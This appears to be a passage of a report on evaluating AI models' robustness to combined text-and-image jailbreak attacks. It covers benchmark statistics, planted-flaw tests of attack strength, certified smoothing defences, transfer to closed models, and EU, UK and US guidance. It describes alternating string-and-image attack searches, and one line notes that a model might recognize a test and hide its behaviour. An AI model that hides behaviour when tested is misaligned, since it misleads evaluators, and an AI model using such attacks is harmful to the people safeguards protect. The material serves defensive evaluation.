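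A test that finds no harmful responses is much stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. In Kaur's calculations, zero harmful responses to 520 prompts multiply the odds that a model's failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by about 14, but multiply the odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by only 1.3. A model that fails on 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 prompts. Keeping that chance below 5% for a model that fails on 0.01% would take almost 30,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

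Even a very large test does not establish how the model behaves on inputs that the test rarely or never includes. This matters more with an attacker, who can search for those inputs directly.

### Can the search find a flaw that someone planted?

Zimmermann and colleagues test an attack on a modified copy of the model that is known to be vulnerable. For an image classifier, they keep every layer except the last. They sample perturbed versions of an image, some well inside the perturbation limit and others at its edge, then train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every image at the edge is a successful attack on the modified classifier. An attack that can't find any of these images is too weak to support a robustness claim about the original model.

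To pass, an attack had to find the planted flaw in at least 95% of cases. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed. In one of them, the attack found the flaw only 4% of the time. After the researchers fixed a fault in the evaluation code and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found it every time. With these changes, the attack also cut the real defence's accuracy from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%. Another defence included a detector that the original attack ignored. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector cut that defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

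A flawed evaluation can still pass the test. Two did, one because it used a working attack with the wrong labels and the other because the planted flaw was so easy to find that random sampling found it more than 75% of the time. The researchers therefore recommend comparing every attack with a random search that makes about as many attempts.

A test for joint attacks needs a flaw that appears only when the string and the signal change together. A new linear last layer isn't enough, because if the string and the signal each add a fixed shift to the model's internal representation, the layer just adds their effects on the score. If both together cross the threshold but neither does alone, each must push the score towards it on its own, so separate searches could find the flaw.

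An evaluator could use a small nonlinear layer to recreate the earlier trap. Planting several flaws with different values of Δ, the measure of interaction, would show which schedules find which kinds of flaw and give an estimate of q. If a search finds a planted flaw in 6 of 20 runs, the estimate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 54%. If q is 12%, ten failures on the real model leave a 22% chance that an attack exists, compared with 2.7% if q is 30%.

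Natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. Kaur recommends measuring the search on a model already known to have the dangerous behaviour, such as an earlier version without the defence. But removing the defence may also remove whatever was blocking the search. A model that recognizes a test and hides its behaviour would also make the estimate of q too high.

### Other checks and their limits

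The theory suggests several further checks, none of which can replace a planted flaw:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, sequential and alternating searches, with varied starting strings and signals | A stall that depends on the schedule or starting point | That no attack exists, since all the searches may share a poor loss or a weak token search |
| Success plotted against compute until it levels off | A budget that was too small | Whether no attacks remain or the search is stuck |
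| A relaxed attack that uses mixtures of tokens | Weaknesses close to real strings | That a real string works if the attack succeeds, or that none does if it fails |
| An attack adapted to the defence | A defence that stops only standard attacks | That a different adaptation would also fail |
| Human testers | Weaknesses in wording and meaning | Resistance to small changes in thousands of pixels or sound entries |

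An attack's curve may level off because the search algorithm has reached its limit. The agent-designed token searches described earlier did better than older ones on the same compute budget, so the evaluator should try a different kind of search before attributing the plateau to the model.

Human testers are especially useful for writing the text of an attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that programs outperformed people at attacking image classifiers, while people still found the worst inputs for language models. In a joint test, a person could write the text while a program fits a new signal to each draft.

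### What can a proof cover?

A certified defence comes with a proof that its answer stays the same under every change within stated limits. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first certified defence against changes to several inputs at once. The defence runs a model on many random selections of pixels, sound frames or other elements and takes the most common answer. If the attacker can change only a few elements, most selections contain no changed elements, which limits how far the vote can shift. Wang and colleagues tested it on road images combined with depth measurements and on emotion recognition in video. But the limits are set by the number of elements changed, so they don't suit an attack that changes every pixel slightly.

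Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, certify a model against added tokens and small image changes together. They use LLaVA-Guard, a filter that labels a text-image pair as safe or unsafe. The method runs the filter on many noisy copies of the input, replacing each token in the added string with a random one 25% of the time and adding random noise to every pixel. The smoothed score is the share of copies that the filter labels unsafe.

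A small change to the input only slightly alters which noisy copies are likely, so the score can't fall far. If the attacker changes only the image, the lowest possible score is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

where p is the original score, ε is the length of the image change, σ is the noise level and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the filter labels 90% of the copies unsafe and ε equals σ, the score must stay above 61%.

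To cover both inputs, the proof considers how much more or less likely the attack makes each noisy copy z:

γ(z) = P(z | altered input) / P(z | original input)

The text noise and image noise are independent, so γ is the text's ratio multiplied by the image's ratio. The proof assumes the worst filter that fits the original score, which labels as unsafe only the copies with the lowest γ. A computer can find the cut-off for γ with a one-dimensional search and calculate how low the score could fall. It repeats this for each permitted text change, or for one representative change if the noise affects them all in the same way.

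Separate robustness proofs for text and images can't simply be combined. In the trap described earlier, both proofs would be correct, but a joint attack could still break the model. Delattre and colleagues prove that certificates based on random noise have the same problem.

They tested the method on memes whose text and image the filter considered safe separately but unsafe together. On 100 examples that at least one of the compared methods could certify, these were the average limits:

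| Certificate | Length of image change | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76, with one added token | 3.07 |

Certifying both inputs therefore had little drawback compared with certifying one, but the certified limits are small. The method could certify almost nothing with five or more added tokens, while the token searches described earlier often use 20. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every entry of a 224 by 224 colour image by 8 levels out of 255 produces a change of length about 12, roughly three times the certified average. When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average certified number of tokens fell to 0.33.

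The certificate also uses a very low threshold, counting an input as still labelled unsafe if the smoothed score stays above 0.0046%, or about one noisy copy in 22,000. A deployed filter would need tens of thousands of runs to reliably distinguish such a score from zero. Computing the full certificate took about 500 seconds per example on an H100 AI processor, so 480 examples would take about 67 hours.

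Delattre and colleagues also attacked the smoothed filter by alternating between changes to the string and changes to the image. Within the certified limits, the attack raised the score for "safe" to about 74%, and four extra tokens raised it to 90%. The score would have to exceed 99.995% to break the filter. The proof covers small changes, and the attack failed with somewhat larger ones, but a better attack might succeed there.

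This certificate covers a filter's choice between two labels. A similar guarantee for a chatbot's answers is much harder to prove, because the model writes them one token at a time and people disagree about which answers are harmful. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), current guarantees largely do not cover attacks on instruction-following and other high-level behaviour.

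### Does a failure on a closed model mean much?

An outside evaluator without a closed model's weights has to find attacks on a surrogate model and try them on the target. A successful attack refutes the robustness claim, but a failure could mean either that the target is robust or that the attack didn't transfer. Suppose the search breaks the surrogate in 60% of runs and 10% of those attacks also work on the target. Then q, the chance that a run finds a working attack if one exists, is 6%, and ten failures lower the probability that an attack exists only from 50% to 35%. The true probability may be higher, since attacks found on the same surrogate can all fail to transfer for the same reason.

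The two halves of a joint attack may transfer differently. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that changes to the input data tend to transfer, while changes to a model's internal representation usually don't. Many vision-language models convert an image into vectors and pass them to a language model. For these models, the researchers treat changes to the image as closer to changes in the representation than to changes in ordinary input.

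Their mathematical example has two models that always give the same outputs but store information in different coordinates. A change to the input affects both equally. A change δ to the representation alters the first model's output by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ), where w is the first model's output weights and Q converts between the coordinates. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the effect on the second model is on average about √(2/(πH)) times as large, and is as likely to have the opposite sign as the same one. With 4,096 dimensions, the effect is about 1.2% as large.

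Gupta and colleagues optimized text strings on two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others, without any image. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, and strings seemed to transfer better between models built on the same language model. Image attacks transferred only when the models represented images in closely matching ways. The calculation assumes that models differ by a random rotation, which real models don't, so it explains why transfer can fail but doesn't predict how often it will. JailBound's success on GPT-4o shows that joint attacks can transfer, but the published results don't show whether the text or the image was responsible.

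A string fitted to an image may work poorly once that image loses its effect. Evaluators should therefore test the closed model with the string alone, the signal alone, both together, and a string optimized without any signal. They should also record the test date, because Rando, Zhang and colleagues warn that companies update closed models without announcing it.

Developers can avoid most of this uncertainty, since they have the weights and can run the joint search on the target itself. They should test the full product as well as the model alone, because filters may stop an attack that the model wouldn't.

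### What do official evaluators and developers require?

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's (2025) Code of Practice for general-purpose AI expects developers to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires developers testing a model to try to bring out its full capabilities with methods that match what likely misusers could do. The examples include more computing power, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts, but not a joint search over text and signals.

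A joint attack still seems to fall under the requirement when it is the strongest known method and likely misusers could run it. But a state-of-the-art method can still find an existing flaw only 5% of the time, so the requirement doesn't settle how strongly a failed attack supports a robustness claim. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also points out that the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter applies only to the few companies that make the most advanced models.

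The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests developers' safeguards and publishes advice on how to do so. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan, with a template for developers to fill in. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US national standards agency, NIST, has appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse.

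*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry group MLCommons, tests eight open models with known jailbreaks, using one text prompt at a time and no access to the weights. It explicitly excludes images and other non-text inputs. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. A good score is no evidence of robustness to joint attacks, and little evidence of robustness to an attacker who adapts.

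Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be robust, but the models may also have misunderstood the altered requests or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. The researchers also found that their automated judges too often labelled safe responses as unsafe. They withheld each model's results by type of harm, partly because of these errors and partly because each type had only 24 requests. Even with a perfect judge, zero successes on 24 requests would rule out only success rates above about 12%.

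Developers seldom publish enough detail for readers to do such calculations. The Future of Life Institute's comparison records flexible limits on computing power in cyber tests and scores based on five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological and similar weapons. These measures help reveal what a model can do, but they don't test whether its safeguards withstand an altered image. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on advanced models and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful results and total cases. None of the documents explained how closely related the cases were.

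### Would this standard cost too much?

Real attackers have limited budgets, and Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. A model doesn't need perfect robustness if nobody has enough to gain from breaking it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues describe a similar view that several imperfect defences together may provide enough security. A small developer might reasonably object to paying for planted flaws, many search schedules and human testers before every release.

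An evaluator who limits a robustness claim to attackers with a certain budget has to measure what an attack costs. The cost of one search can be misleading when many people can reuse the result. If finding a string and image that work on many requests costs $10,000 and a thousand people use them, the search costs $10 per person.

Money spent on improving and checking the search may also save far more on benchmark prompts. Kaur's calculation assumes that unsafe models respond harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones to 0.05%. If a campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones fails, that failure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 benchmark prompts with no harmful responses. Reporting the number of cases, successes and restarts takes almost no effort.

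The evidence an evaluator needs depends on the harm a wrong decision would do. If releasing an unsafe model would do ten times as much harm as delaying a safe one, an evaluator who starts from even odds needs evidence that shifts them by a factor of ten. That takes 7 independent failed restarts if each restart finds an existing attack 30% of the time, and 45 if each finds it 5% of the time. If the unsafe release would do a hundred times as much harm, the numbers rise to 13 and 90.

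An evaluator who lacks the resources for that can make a narrower claim. They could report that an alternating attack with access to the weights succeeded on none of 480 requests in ten restarts, and found a planted joint flaw in 6 of 20 trial runs. They would also state the compute used and the limits on the string and signal. Readers could then judge how strongly the failed attack supports a robustness claim.
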